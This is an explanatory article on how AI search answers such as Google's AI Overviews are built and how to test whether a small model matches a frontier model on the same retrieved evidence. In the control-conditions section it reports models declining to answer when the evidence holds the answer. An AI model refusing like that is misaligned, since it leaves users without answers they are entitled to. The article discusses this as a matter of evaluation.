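# Can a small language model summarise search results as well as a frontier model? Building and evaluating AI search answers

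## What search-answer features are and what matching a frontier model means

A search-answer feature is the part of a search engine that answers a query using pages the engine has retrieved, and cites those pages. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, which appears automatically above the list of links. Google's AI Mode lets users ask follow-up questions in a conversation. According to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), the company has since combined the two into a single search experience.

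Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that in June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion. These figures count people, and any given search may not produce an overview. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from one location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7% of them returned an overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. These rates imply that about one trending query in thirteen was a question, so the overall rate greatly understates how often people who type whole questions see an overview. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026, with a median length of 31 words, and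 96.4% returned an overview.

### One query, from question to cited answer

Suppose someone searches Google for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from the company's guide for website owners. According to Google's account, quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), its ranking systems return a list of pages from the search index, as they would for any query. The systems check that these results are relevant, then pass snippets (short extracts) from them to a language model.

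The model may also run searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's lawn example, the model might search at the same time for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent them. It then writes a few paragraphs based on all the results, with links to the pages that support them. Further checks run before the user sees anything. Google can also withhold the answer. Xu and colleagues report, from the company's own description, that an overview appears only where it adds something to the ordinary results and where Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses".

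The *writer* is the model that turns retrieved text into the answer, and the *evidence* is the text it receives. The distinction matters because a better writer cannot fix gaps in the evidence. If the best advice on the lawn is on a retrieved page but not in the snippet, a stronger writer given the same snippets will not receive that advice either.

### Language models, parameters and the price of size

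A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each *token* (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. It builds an answer by adding one token and repeating the calculation. The *parameters* are the numbers used in that calculation, which the developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of text. This procedure does not look up facts. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) relays Google's point that generative models predict a likely sequence of words, so their output may contain inaccuracies. A model that answers without retrieved text is answering *closed-book*.

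In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant pages and copies text from them into the model's input alongside the question. The model then uses this input to generate an answer. Google's developer documentation lists newer information and checkable sources among the benefits. The model still only predicts likely words, but the retrieved text makes the right ones more likely, so the model makes things up less often, though it still does so sometimes.

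Retrieval is also what gives a small model a chance of matching a frontier model, because it changes what the model has to be good at. Without retrieval, the model needs to have the fact stored in its parameters, and a larger model can store more facts. With the evidence in its input, the model instead has to pick out the relevant sentence, notice when two pages disagree, and restate the content without distorting it.

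A larger model is slower and more expensive to run because the chip has more parameters to read and compute with. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion takes up 140. In the simplest design, the chip reads every parameter from memory to produce each token. On a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second, that takes 4 milliseconds or 35, which limits a single answer to 250 tokens a second for the smaller model and about 29 for the larger. Operators reduce this burden by generating many answers at once, so that many users share each read. The arithmetic still grows with size, at roughly two operations per parameter for every token, including the tokens of the evidence.

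Many recent large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The total parameter count determines how much memory these models need, but the amount of computation per token depends mostly on the size of the part it passes through.

### Three kinds of small model

For a search engine, a small model is one cheap enough to run on every query. A frontier model is one of the strongest available when the test is run, so a claim to have matched the frontier in 2024 refers to the models of that year. "Small" is the looser term and covers three kinds of model.

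Models under about 10 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fit on a single good graphics card. Mid-size open-weight models have tens of billions of parameters, sometimes a little over 100 billion, and usually need one or more data-centre chips. "Open-weight" means the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download. Some models don't fit neatly into either size group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, so it needs as much memory as a mid-size model but much less computation.

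The remaining kind is the cheap tier of a closed family, such as Google's Flash and Flash-Lite models. The developer sells access to these models but does not release their parameters. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $9.00 per million output tokens, and lists its parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore sort closed models only by price and place in the developer's range.

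Neither is a good measure of size. A price includes the seller's margin, and Google raised the price for this version of Flash while keeping the name. A cheap tier isn't necessarily weaker at everything, either. The same article reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash trails the leading models on general intelligence, knowledge and coding but ranks first on one benchmark of agent tasks. A team can therefore learn very little from a good Flash result about an 8-billion-parameter model it might run on its own hardware.

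At the listed rates, a 400-token answer based on 5,000 tokens of evidence costs about 1.1 cents, two thirds of it for reading the evidence. That answer is close in length to the overviews Agnoli and colleagues collected, which averaged 283 words. A million such answers a day would cost about $11,000, or $110,000 with a model at ten times the price.

### Which model writes AI Overviews

People often say that AI Overviews come from a small model. This is an inference, because Google does not publish the model's size, but it has some support. The feature serves an enormous number of searches and has to be quick. When Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode, it advertised the model as offering reasoning "at the speed you expect of Search". In July 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was rolling out in Search, and gave "agentic search" as an example of its use. Search Engine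 Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) added that the model was probably writing AI Overviews too, but labelled this an assumption.

Other evidence makes it harder to tell which model writes AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues describe it as a custom Gemini model, which may not be identical to anything on Google's price list. Google's *Just ask anything* announced Gemini 3 as the default for AI Overviews worldwide, but the Gemini 3 family includes both cheap and expensive models. Google may also use more than one model at a time. Before that change, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*, a router (a program that assigns each query to a model) sent only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3. The practice seems to have continued, since Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*,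 reports that Google has used that model for the hardest AI Overview questions since November 2026.

A cheap model probably writes most overviews, and a stronger one probably handles the rest. But nobody outside Google can tell which model wrote a particular overview, so a bad one is poor evidence about small models. The model behind AI Mode has also become harder to identify. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, noted in November that the header no longer names the model in use.

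### Correct, complete, supported, or silent

To ask whether one writer matches another is to ask on what measure. Suppose the owner of the lawn now asks whether the weedkiller glyphosate will clear the weeds without harming the grass. It will not, because glyphosate kills most lawn grasses as well. Two short answers show how truth and citation can come apart:

- "No, glyphosate kills the grass too", with a link to a page about mowing height that never mentions glyphosate. The answer is correct but unsupported.
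- "Yes, glyphosate kills the weeds and spares the grass", with a link to a forum post that makes exactly this mistake. The answer is supported but wrong.

*Correctness* is whether the answer is true. *Support*, which many papers call grounding, is whether the cited text backs the statement that carries the citation. A checker that only compares answers with their cited pages will pass the forum answer and fail the true one. Agnoli and colleagues found that the accuracy of real health overviews was unrelated to how well their citations supported them. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

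*Coverage* is the share of the necessary facts that an answer contains. Evaluators often break the ideal answer into *nuggets*, short single facts, and mark each as vital or merely useful. For the glyphosate question, one vital nugget is that the product kills grass. Another might be that selective herbicides kill broadleaf weeds but spare most lawn grasses. A plain "no" with a good citation is correct and supported, but it contains only the first nugget, so it doesn't tell the owner what to use instead.

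*Abstention* is declining to answer, or showing no generated answer, when the evidence is insufficient. A writer confined to its evidence should have declined if the search had returned only the page on mowing height, but should have answered if the search had returned a clear page on glyphosate. A count of refusals is therefore of little use unless someone has checked what the evidence contained.

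### Four claims in one sentence

"A small model matches a frontier model" can report any of four comparisons, and each one bears on a different decision.

| Comparison | What differs between the two sides | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, different writer | The model only | Which model should write the answers, once the search part is settled? |
| Whole product against whole product | Index, ranking, evidence, writer, rules for withholding an answer | Which search product should a person or company use? |
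| Small model with search against large model without | The model and its access to evidence | Is the money better spent on search or on a larger model? |
| One reading of the top results against a model that can search again | The amount of searching, and often the model too | Which queries deserve a slower and dearer search? |

Only the same-evidence comparison separates a model's writing from the quality of the search results. The tester saves one set of retrieved text, the *frozen evidence*, and gives it unchanged to every model. If a small model and a frontier model then write equally good answers, the search engine can use the small one for queries of that kind without losing answer quality. The tester still has to check each tie, because two models also tie when the evidence lacks the answer and both fail.

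Comparing whole products is useful to a buyer, who gets the whole product, but it doesn't show an engineer why one did worse. If AI Overviews lost to a rival on the lawn question, the cause could be a snippet with too little information, a router that picked the cheaper model, or the writing itself.

Comparing a small model that has search with a large model that doesn't mostly tests the value of search. Suppose a regulator withdrew a herbicide last month. A small model given the announcement can report the withdrawal, while a frontier model without search has no access to anything published after its training ended. That is a good argument for paying for retrieval, but it doesn't show how the two models would compare if both wrote from the same announcement.

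Searching again is easy to confuse with query fan-out. Google describes fan-out queries as running concurrently, so none of them can depend on another's results. A model that searches in rounds can use a detail from the first results, such as the fact that the right herbicide depends on the species of grass, to frame the next query. Every round adds delay and more text to process, so whether this is worthwhile for ordinary questions is an open question for each search engine. When the model that searches again is also the larger one, its lead could come from its size or from the extra searches. Separating these effects requires another run in which the small model can also search again.

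## How a search-answer feature is built

Most of the work behind a search answer happens before the language model receives any text. Software decides whether the query should get a written answer, turns it into one or more searches, retrieves and ranks pages, cuts them into passages, and keeps as many passages as fit in the model's input. The model then writes the answer, and either the model or a later program adds the citations. Engineers sometimes change the order or skip a step. When the other steps are done well, the model has less to do, which matters most when the model is small.

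### Deciding whether to answer

A search engine can decide whether to show an AI answer from the query alone, before using any compute to write one, or after retrieving the evidence. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes rules of both kinds. Google tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them for breaking news, where the facts can change within minutes. It also tries to withhold them when a search hits a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good information. Uncommon and nonsensical queries often hit data voids, and the few pages that match them may have been written as jokes.

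A feature that skips queries with poor evidence makes its model look better, because no model could have answered those queries well. Google said in March 2025 that AI Mode would answer far more queries than AI Overviews, and more complex ones. Any difference between their error rates therefore reflects different sets of questions as well as different models.

### Turning the question into searches

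People's questions often make poor search queries. Google gives the example of someone who asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs and then asks, "Which one lives longer?" Searching for those words alone would not help, so the system has to add the animals to the query. Brave, which makes a web browser and runs its own search index, also checks the spelling of every query by default.

Splitting a query helps when it has several parts. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, imagines someone looking for project software that works offline, costs little per user and connects to their customer database. Query fan-out looks up each requirement separately, so the answer doesn't depend on finding one page that covers them all. Owen also notes that one of the searches may find very little, and the finished answer may not show which part relies on it. The software can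 make this easier to spot by labelling each passage with the search that found it.

Google credits Hydrogen with better fan-out and a broader range of links, according to Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). Switching models at Google can therefore change the evidence an answer uses as well as how it is written, so comparing answers from before and after the switch mixes the two effects.

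### Retrieving and ranking

Commercial search engines reveal little about how they rank text for the model that writes the answer, but academic evaluations publish their methods. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of search evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organisers set 105 queries, each several sentences long. They also supplied a ranked list of passages for each query, for teams that wanted to work only on writing the answers.

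Two programs searched the collection. SPLADE-v3 represents a passage as a weighted list of words, including related words the passage doesn't contain, and is good at matching specific terms. Arctic-Embed-L turns a passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so it can find passages that use different wording from the query. Each program returned its top 1,000 passages.

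The organisers merged the lists by *reciprocal rank fusion*. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(k + r) over the lists, where r is its rank in each list and k is a constant, commonly 60. With k = 60, a passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or about 0.031. A passage ranked first in one list and fortieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026, so it ranks lower in the merged list.

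These retrievers are fast because they process every passage before a query arrives. A *reranker* processes the query and the candidate passages together, which is slower but usually more accurate. The TREC organisers used a reranker with 32 billion parameters to reorder the top 1,000 candidates, and kept the best 100. If each passage has 200 tokens, the reranker must process at least 200,000 tokens for one query, forty times the 5,000 tokens of evidence in the earlier cost example. A pipeline with a small writer can thus rely on a larger and more expensive model to filter the passages first. Good answers from such a pipeline don't show that the small model could summarise raw search results well.

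Google can use its existing ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. However, it may have fewer pages to choose from for AI answers than for ordinary results. Google says a site is eligible only if it is included in the generative AI features in Search Console, the company's tool for site owners. If the best page on lawn weeds is on a site that isn't included, the model writing the answer won't receive it, however good the ranking is.

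### From pages to passages: Brave's LLM Context

Brave sells this part of the pipeline as a service called LLM Context. A developer sends in a query and gets back text that is ready to put into any language model's input. Brave describes the process in three stages:

1. An ordinary search of Brave's index finds the most relevant pages.
2. Software converts the code of those pages into *chunks*, Brave's word for passages, while the request is running. It handles tables, program code, forum threads and YouTube captions separately from plain prose, and can pick out single rows of a table.
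3. A ranking system that Brave trained for the purpose selects the chunks most relevant to the query and packs them into the space the developer has allowed.

The TREC collection's builders instead cut each document into passages in advance, by sliding a window along the text. A search over passages can find one good paragraph in a page that is mostly about something else, whereas Brave's first stage may never select that page. But Brave's software only has to process pages that have already ranked well, and it can use the query when extracting text from them.

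How a page is split into passages can change how the model writing the answer understands it. Suppose the page for a lawn herbicide has a table row that reads "St Augustine grass: do not apply", but names the product only at the top. If the passage containing that row leaves out the name, the model has to guess which product the warning is about. A larger model will probably guess better because it has stored more facts, so poor splitting can create a gap between two models that better passages would remove. Google tells website owners that they don't need to break their pages into small pieces for AI, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. The search engine is therefore responsible for splitting pages and for any mistakes in how it does so.

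The last choice before the model writes the answer is how much text to give it. LLM Context lets developers cap the total number of tokens, the number of pages and the amount taken from each page. With a cap of 5,000 tokens and chunks of 250 tokens, the model gets twenty chunks. A limit of two chunks per page would spread these over at least ten pages, so any disagreement between sources is more likely to show up. But the limit could also cut off the second half of the only page that answers the question properly.

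A bigger context budget raises the chance that the evidence contains the answer, but it costs more and gives the writer more irrelevant text to sort through. Teams that used the full TREC lists had up to 100 passages for an answer of at most 400 words, so their writers had to do much of the selection. A short, well-ranked context suits a small writer better, provided the ranking hasn't dropped anything the answer needs.

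Preparing better passages adds far less delay than using a model several times the size. Brave reports, from its own measurements, that LLM Context adds less than 130 milliseconds to a normal search and takes less than 600 milliseconds in total at the 90th percentile, the level that nine requests in ten stay within. The memory speeds worked out earlier imply that a 400-token answer takes at least 1.6 seconds from a model with 8 billion parameters and about 14 seconds from one with 70 billion. Operators can shorten the longer time by spreading the model over several chips, but the extra chips cost money.

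Brave's prepared search results are also cheap, at $5 per thousand requests, or half a cent each, compared with about 1.1 cents for writing the answer in the earlier example. Brave separately claims that this preparation lets a weaker model beat a stronger one, and supports that claim with its own quality test.

### Writing the answer

The model that writes the answer usually receives instructions, the question and the selected passages, each with a number or other label. The developer decides how long the answer should be, whether the model may add facts from memory, what it should do when the passages don't contain the answer, and how much reasoning it may do first. The task is easiest for a small model when the answer is short, in plain prose and drawn only from the passages, and when the instructions clearly allow the model to decline to answer.

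Google promises more images, comparison tables and custom tools in its search answers with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A table is harder to write from evidence than a paragraph because every cell needs a fact, and the layout can lead the model to fill cells without evidence. Owen warns that such a table can make a guess look like settled fact.

Training also affects how well a model sticks to its evidence. In 2025 Google said it had trained AI Mode's model with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rewarded statements that were likely to be accurate and were supported by the model's inputs. A developer who buys access to a general Gemini model may not benefit from that training, so the quality of Google's answers may not indicate how well the public model would perform in another company's pipeline.

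### What Google has said about its models

The customised Gemini model behind AI Overviews has changed since Google described it in March 2025. Gemini 3 became the default on 27 January 2026, the day 9to5Google published *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026). About a week earlier, Google had announced Gemini 3 Pro for some complex overview queries, but only for paying subscribers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026).

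Stein (2026), Google's vice president of product for Search, announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* on 12 November 2026 that Google was bringing Hydrogen to Search globally. Owen relays a statement from The Verge in which Stein said Google uses Hydrogen for the hardest overview questions.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Hydrogen as fast and cost-efficient. Owen, drawing on TechCrunch, names Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon as Google's frontier models. But Google reports that Hydrogen beats Argon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

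The model that writes the answer can also depend on whether the user has a paid plan. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*, reported on 3 December that subscribers to Google's paid AI plans could now use that newer model in AI Mode. Anyone who tests AI Mode should therefore record whether the account was paid.

### Two ways to attach citations

In one design, the model adds citations as it writes. Each passage in the input has a number, the model puts that number after a sentence that cites the passage, and software turns the number into a link. TREC asked for answers in this general form, with each sentence tied to the passages that support it.

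Upadhyay and colleagues print a sample answer by Qwen3 32B, a mid-size open-weight model, to a question about the place of sport in society. It shows how uneven citations can be. Nine of the answer's thirteen sentences end with a citation. The broad closing summary has one, but a specific statement that Black women are underrepresented in field hockey and golf does not. The next sentence after that statement has a citation, but a reader can't tell whether it covers both.

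The model predicts a citation number like any other token, so it can produce the wrong one. But the cited passage was at least in the model's input when it wrote the sentence. This design requires more of a small model, which must both compose the answer and match each fact to its source passage.

The alternative is to have the language model write plain text, then use a separate program to match the finished sentences to passages. The program might look for the passage closest in meaning, or use another language model to check whether a passage implies the sentence. The model writing the answer then doesn't have to keep track of which passage supports each sentence, and the search engine can leave out a link when nothing matches well enough.

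The drawback is that the program can cite a page the answer did not come from. Suppose the writer recalls from its training that glyphosate kills lawn grass, and the matching program then finds a university page with the same fact. The page supports the sentence, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the writer relied on it. The writer's next sentence from memory could be false, and the good link beside the first sentence makes the second look more trustworthy.

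Matching sources to claims by closeness of meaning alone can attach a source that contradicts the claim. "Glyphosate spares the grass" and "glyphosate does not spare the grass" share a subject and nearly all their words, so a crude matcher may cite the second as support for the first. Checking whether one text implies the other should catch this, but it requires another model call.

In the 2025 document, Google said that AI Mode's models could identify more supporting pages while generating a response, which suggests that its systems do some searching during the writing. PPC Land gives this as the reason an overview can link to a wider range of pages than the ten results below it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Fan-out searches would produce such links too, so the figure doesn't show how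 many of the cited pages were in the model's input when it wrote the overview.

### Final checks

After the model drafts an answer, software can delete unsupported sentences, remove bad links or withhold the whole answer. Google applies its SafeSearch filters, spam protections and content policies to AI Overviews. For many questions about health or money, they also include advice on when to consult an expert or verify the information.

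Checking the full answer conflicts with displaying it quickly. Many products *stream* their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. In a post updated in September 2025, Brave said its search answers took under 4.5 seconds on average to finish streaming. To check the whole text, a product has to either hold it back for that long or remove sentences that people have already read. Checking each sentence before displaying it shortens the wait, but can't catch a contradiction between the opening and a sentence the model hasn't written yet.

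### One pass or repeated searches

The process described so far is a single pass, in which the writer uses only the first round of search results. An *agent* works in a loop instead. The model reads the first results and outputs either an answer or another query. If it outputs a query, the software runs the search, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again.

Searching in a loop can make up for a bad first search, but it is harder for the model. In a single pass, a small model has to extract and restate what it receives. As an agent, it also has to notice that something is missing, choose the next search, and decide when to stop. A model that writes well from good evidence may do these other tasks badly, so a tie between two models in a single pass is weak evidence of how they would compare as agents.

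Brave offers both kinds of search and has published results for them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI that each have one accepted answer. Its standard mode, which searches once and doesn't reason first, answered 90.8% correctly. Its research mode, which reasons before answering and can search repeatedly, scored 93.3%. When Brave limited the research mode to one search, it scored 90.5%, so the improvement on these questions came from the extra searches rather than from reasoning alone.

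The set has about 4,300 questions, so the improvement amounts to roughly 120 more correct answers. That is fewer than the 167 marking errors Brave's staff found when they reviewed 292 answers that the automatic judge had marked wrong. In those 167 cases, the judge had rejected a valid answer, or the official answer was wrong or oversimplified.

The research mode averaged seven queries, 210 pages and 74 seconds per question. At Brave's price of $4 per thousand searches, seven searches cost 2.8 cents before any charge for tokens, compared with 0.4 cents for one. But more than half the questions needed only one search, and the median time was 24 seconds, so a minority of hard questions pushed up the average. For short factual questions like these, a search engine could answer most queries in one pass and use the loop only when the first search fails, if it can detect those failures.

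## Designing a fair test

A same-evidence comparison, in which only the model changes, has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, and set some aside for adjusting the instructions.
2. Run each remaining query through the search pipeline and save the exact text that would go to the writer.
3. Give that text to every writer, with the same task and the same limit on length.
4. Repeat each run several times, using the settings the product would use.
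5. Remove the model names, shuffle the answers, and only then grade them.

Engineers often develop their instructions while working with one model, and the wording may not suit another, which can bias the comparison. In a fair test, engineers make the same number of attempts to improve each model's instructions, using set-aside queries that don't count towards the result.

Graders should not see which model wrote each answer, because they may be more generous to the expensive model. If one model puts its links in brackets and the other puts them at the end, graders can tell the models apart by layout, so software should convert all the answers to one format before grading.

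### Choosing the queries

A search engine's own log is the best source of test queries, because a random sample from it contains each kind of query about as often as people search for it. However, outsiders rarely have access to such a log, and it has no reference answers, so someone has to research each one. Rare but risky queries, such as questions about drug doses, may barely appear in a random sample. The tester can include extra ones and give each less weight in the overall score.

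Trending searches are public, and Xu and colleagues used them to study AI Overviews, exporting Google's daily lists in 19 categories. Sports made up 51.4% of their queries and health 0.5%, and about 41% were two words long. Such lists are weighted towards news topics, so they miss much of what people ask all year round, such as how to get rid of lawn weeds. Many of the answers also change quickly, so a reference answer about a match in progress can only be used with evidence saved at the same moment.

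Agnoli and colleagues took their test questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released for testing chatbots. Doctors had already written grading criteria for each conversation, so the researchers didn't have to decide what a good answer should contain. But the questions are longer than typical Google searches, and some contain several turns of conversation. The researchers repeated their analysis on 1,714 single-turn questions of at most 44 words. Their main conclusions held, but the share of overviews with no citations fell from 9.4% to 5.8%, so the form of a question can affect the result even when the subject is the same.

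Short trivia questions are the easiest to grade, but they leave out most of what makes summarising hard, such as combining several pages, explaining a disagreement or deciding what to omit. A team without a query log can use several of these sources, but it should report a separate score for each, because a single average would depend on how many queries came from each source.

### SimpleQA and its answer key

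SimpleQA, the trivia set in Brave's tests, has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI made it to test what models know without search, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A paid writer had to find a question with one answer that would not change over time, and supply a page that supported the answer. The writer could keep the question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed.

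OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions to estimate how many errors remained. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen were actually right, and 13 were the third person's mistakes. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions or the answer key, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, some had more than one right answer, and for others reputable sources disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

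If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, that makes little difference when models score 40%. But Brave's research mode scored 93.3%, so errors at that rate could account for nearly half of its apparent mistakes. When two search products both score above 90%, much of the difference between their scores may come from how often each happens to agree with the key's wrong answers.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions. Although the new set is known for its corrected answers, they removed most of the questions for other reasons:

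| Reason for removing questions | Number removed |
|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Source site restricts use by AI companies | 809 |
| Too many questions on one topic or with one type of answer | 637 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that knew that subject had an advantage. The 145 ambiguous or disputed questions were about 12% of those left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate for the whole set. The gap is partly because the two figures count different things. But when Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they also favoured those that leading models got wrong. This tends to select bad questions as well as hard ones, because a faulty answer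 key makes a right answer look wrong.

The new set also gives a range for many numerical answers. For a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, it accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, while the old key had only 8,282. Under the revised grading instructions, the grader ignores extra information that doesn't contradict the answer and counts a list of guesses with no final choice as no attempt.

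These changes make SimpleQA Verified a better test of memory, but not of search answers. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models can use search tools, and recommend the set only for testing models without them. If two models both get almost everything right, the test doesn't show how they would do on harder material.

SimpleQA Verified corrects errors in SimpleQA, but its questions are no closer to everyday searches. The AI company Oumi ran SimpleQA's questions through Google for The New York Times in October 2025 and February 2026. Google objected that the set contained errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article. Oumi says Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, though the second objection applies to that set too.

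Models can also learn published questions during training, so freshly written questions are the surest protection. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own tests on the corrected set, flags the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct on its *SimpleQA Verified* page as probably having learned the questions this way.

### Freezing the evidence

The TREC 2025 track separated writing from search by running two tasks. In the full task, each team searched the document collection with its own software. In the Augmented Generation task, every team wrote answers of up to 400 words from the same ranked passages, supplied by the organisers, and had to cite passages from that list in each sentence. One team therefore couldn't outperform another in this task by finding better pages.

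A difference in results can still come from things other than the model. Upadhyay and colleagues gave every team the same input, but the teams chose their own models, instructions and methods. To compare models, one team has to change only the model and keep everything else the same.

The TREC queries also limit what the results can show. The organisers used software to turn clusters of related questions, such as "Are professional athletes overpaid?", into requests of two or three sentences. These requests are a good test of whether a writer covers every part of a broad request, but few people type such things into a search box. Human assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 queries.

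A tester who freezes evidence should save the passages in order, with their labels, page titles and dates. The tester should also apply any length limit before sending the text to the models, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A cap of 5,000 tokens could include the final passage for one model and cut it for another.

Nobody outside the company can do this with a live product. Oumi acknowledges that it doesn't know what text Google gave Gemini for each overview. It assumed that the text included the title, address and highlighted extract of each cited page, and analysed only overviews for which it could find every extract. If a statement is missing from those extracts, it may be fabricated, or it may come from a page that the overview didn't cite.

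A test on saved passages doesn't measure how well a model chooses searches. If the product searches in rounds, the models should also be tested with each doing its own searching. The results on saved passages then show how much of any lead in that second test comes from the writing.

### Control conditions

A model can score well on frozen evidence without using it, because it may already know the answers. The tester can check by asking the same questions closed-book, without the passages. Larger and newer models remember more. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly from memory, compared with 8.6% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So when a frontier model beats a small one on the same passages, some of its lead may come from memory.

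*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested each model without retrieved text to find which questions it could answer from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters could answer 18.5% of the questions, and one with 1.5 billion could answer 9.0%. The most useful questions for comparing how well two models use retrieved text are those that neither can answer from memory. But these are likely to be more obscure than usual, so the score on them should appear alongside the overall score.

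The next control gives the model a passage known to contain the answer, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on the search. Pandey looked for such passages in a sample of Wikipedia and found one for 756 of 1,000 questions, but the software checked only that the accepted answer appeared somewhere in the passage. A passage can contain "1986" without saying that a museum opened that year, so a person should confirm that each passage answers its question.

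In the last control, the tester deletes every passage that contains the answer and keeps the other passages on the same subject. A model that uses only the passages it is given should then abstain, as in the glyphosate example. If it still gives the correct answer, it has answered from memory, which may be wrong on the next question. The tester should count these answers separately from both errors and abstentions.

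A model that declines every question would get a perfect score on this control, so the same questions have to appear both with and without a passage that contains the answer. Declining to answer when the passage has the answer is also a common mistake. In Pandey's results, refusals and hedges made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures on questions where it had a passage with the answer.

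The wording of the instructions can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. When Epoch AI gave models only the question, with no sources to consult, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch then added an instruction to guess, and the average rate across the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Guessing is useful when testing a model's memory but dangerous in a search answer. A team should measure how often a model declines under the instructions its product will use, because the rate on a public leaderboard may not apply to that product.

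### Varying the writer and the evidence

The clearest way to compare the benefits of a better model and better search is to test both models on both kinds of evidence. The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage of correct answers on the same set of questions.

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Gain from better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small writer | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| Frontier writer | 74% | 84% | 10 points |
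| Frontier writer's lead | 12 points | 4 points | |

The small model with strong evidence scores 80%, while the frontier model with weak evidence scores 74%. A company that tested only those two combinations could truthfully advertise that its small model had beaten a frontier model, even though the frontier model writes better from either set of evidence. The small model wins this comparison because strong evidence adds 18 points to its score, and the frontier model leads by only 12 points when both models use weak evidence.

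The frontier model's lead shrinks from 12 points to 4 as the evidence improves. This may be because strong passages state the answer outright, while weak ones require the model to infer it or fill a gap from memory. Both models may also be close to the highest score they can reach, especially if errors in the answer key lower that maximum. The control conditions help to distinguish between these explanations. If the frontier model's lead on weak evidence disappears for questions that neither model can answer without the passages, the lead probably came from memory.

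The frontier model's lead in a real product depends on how often the product's search succeeds. If 70% of queries get strong evidence and 30% get weak evidence, and the leads in the table hold for each group, its overall lead is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 points. A test that used only queries with strong evidence would show a lead of 4 points and understate the gap users would see.

### Repeating each query

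The same query can produce a different answer each time. Software usually picks each token partly at random, favouring the more likely ones, and a live search may also return different pages. According to the Miami Herald article, Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart.

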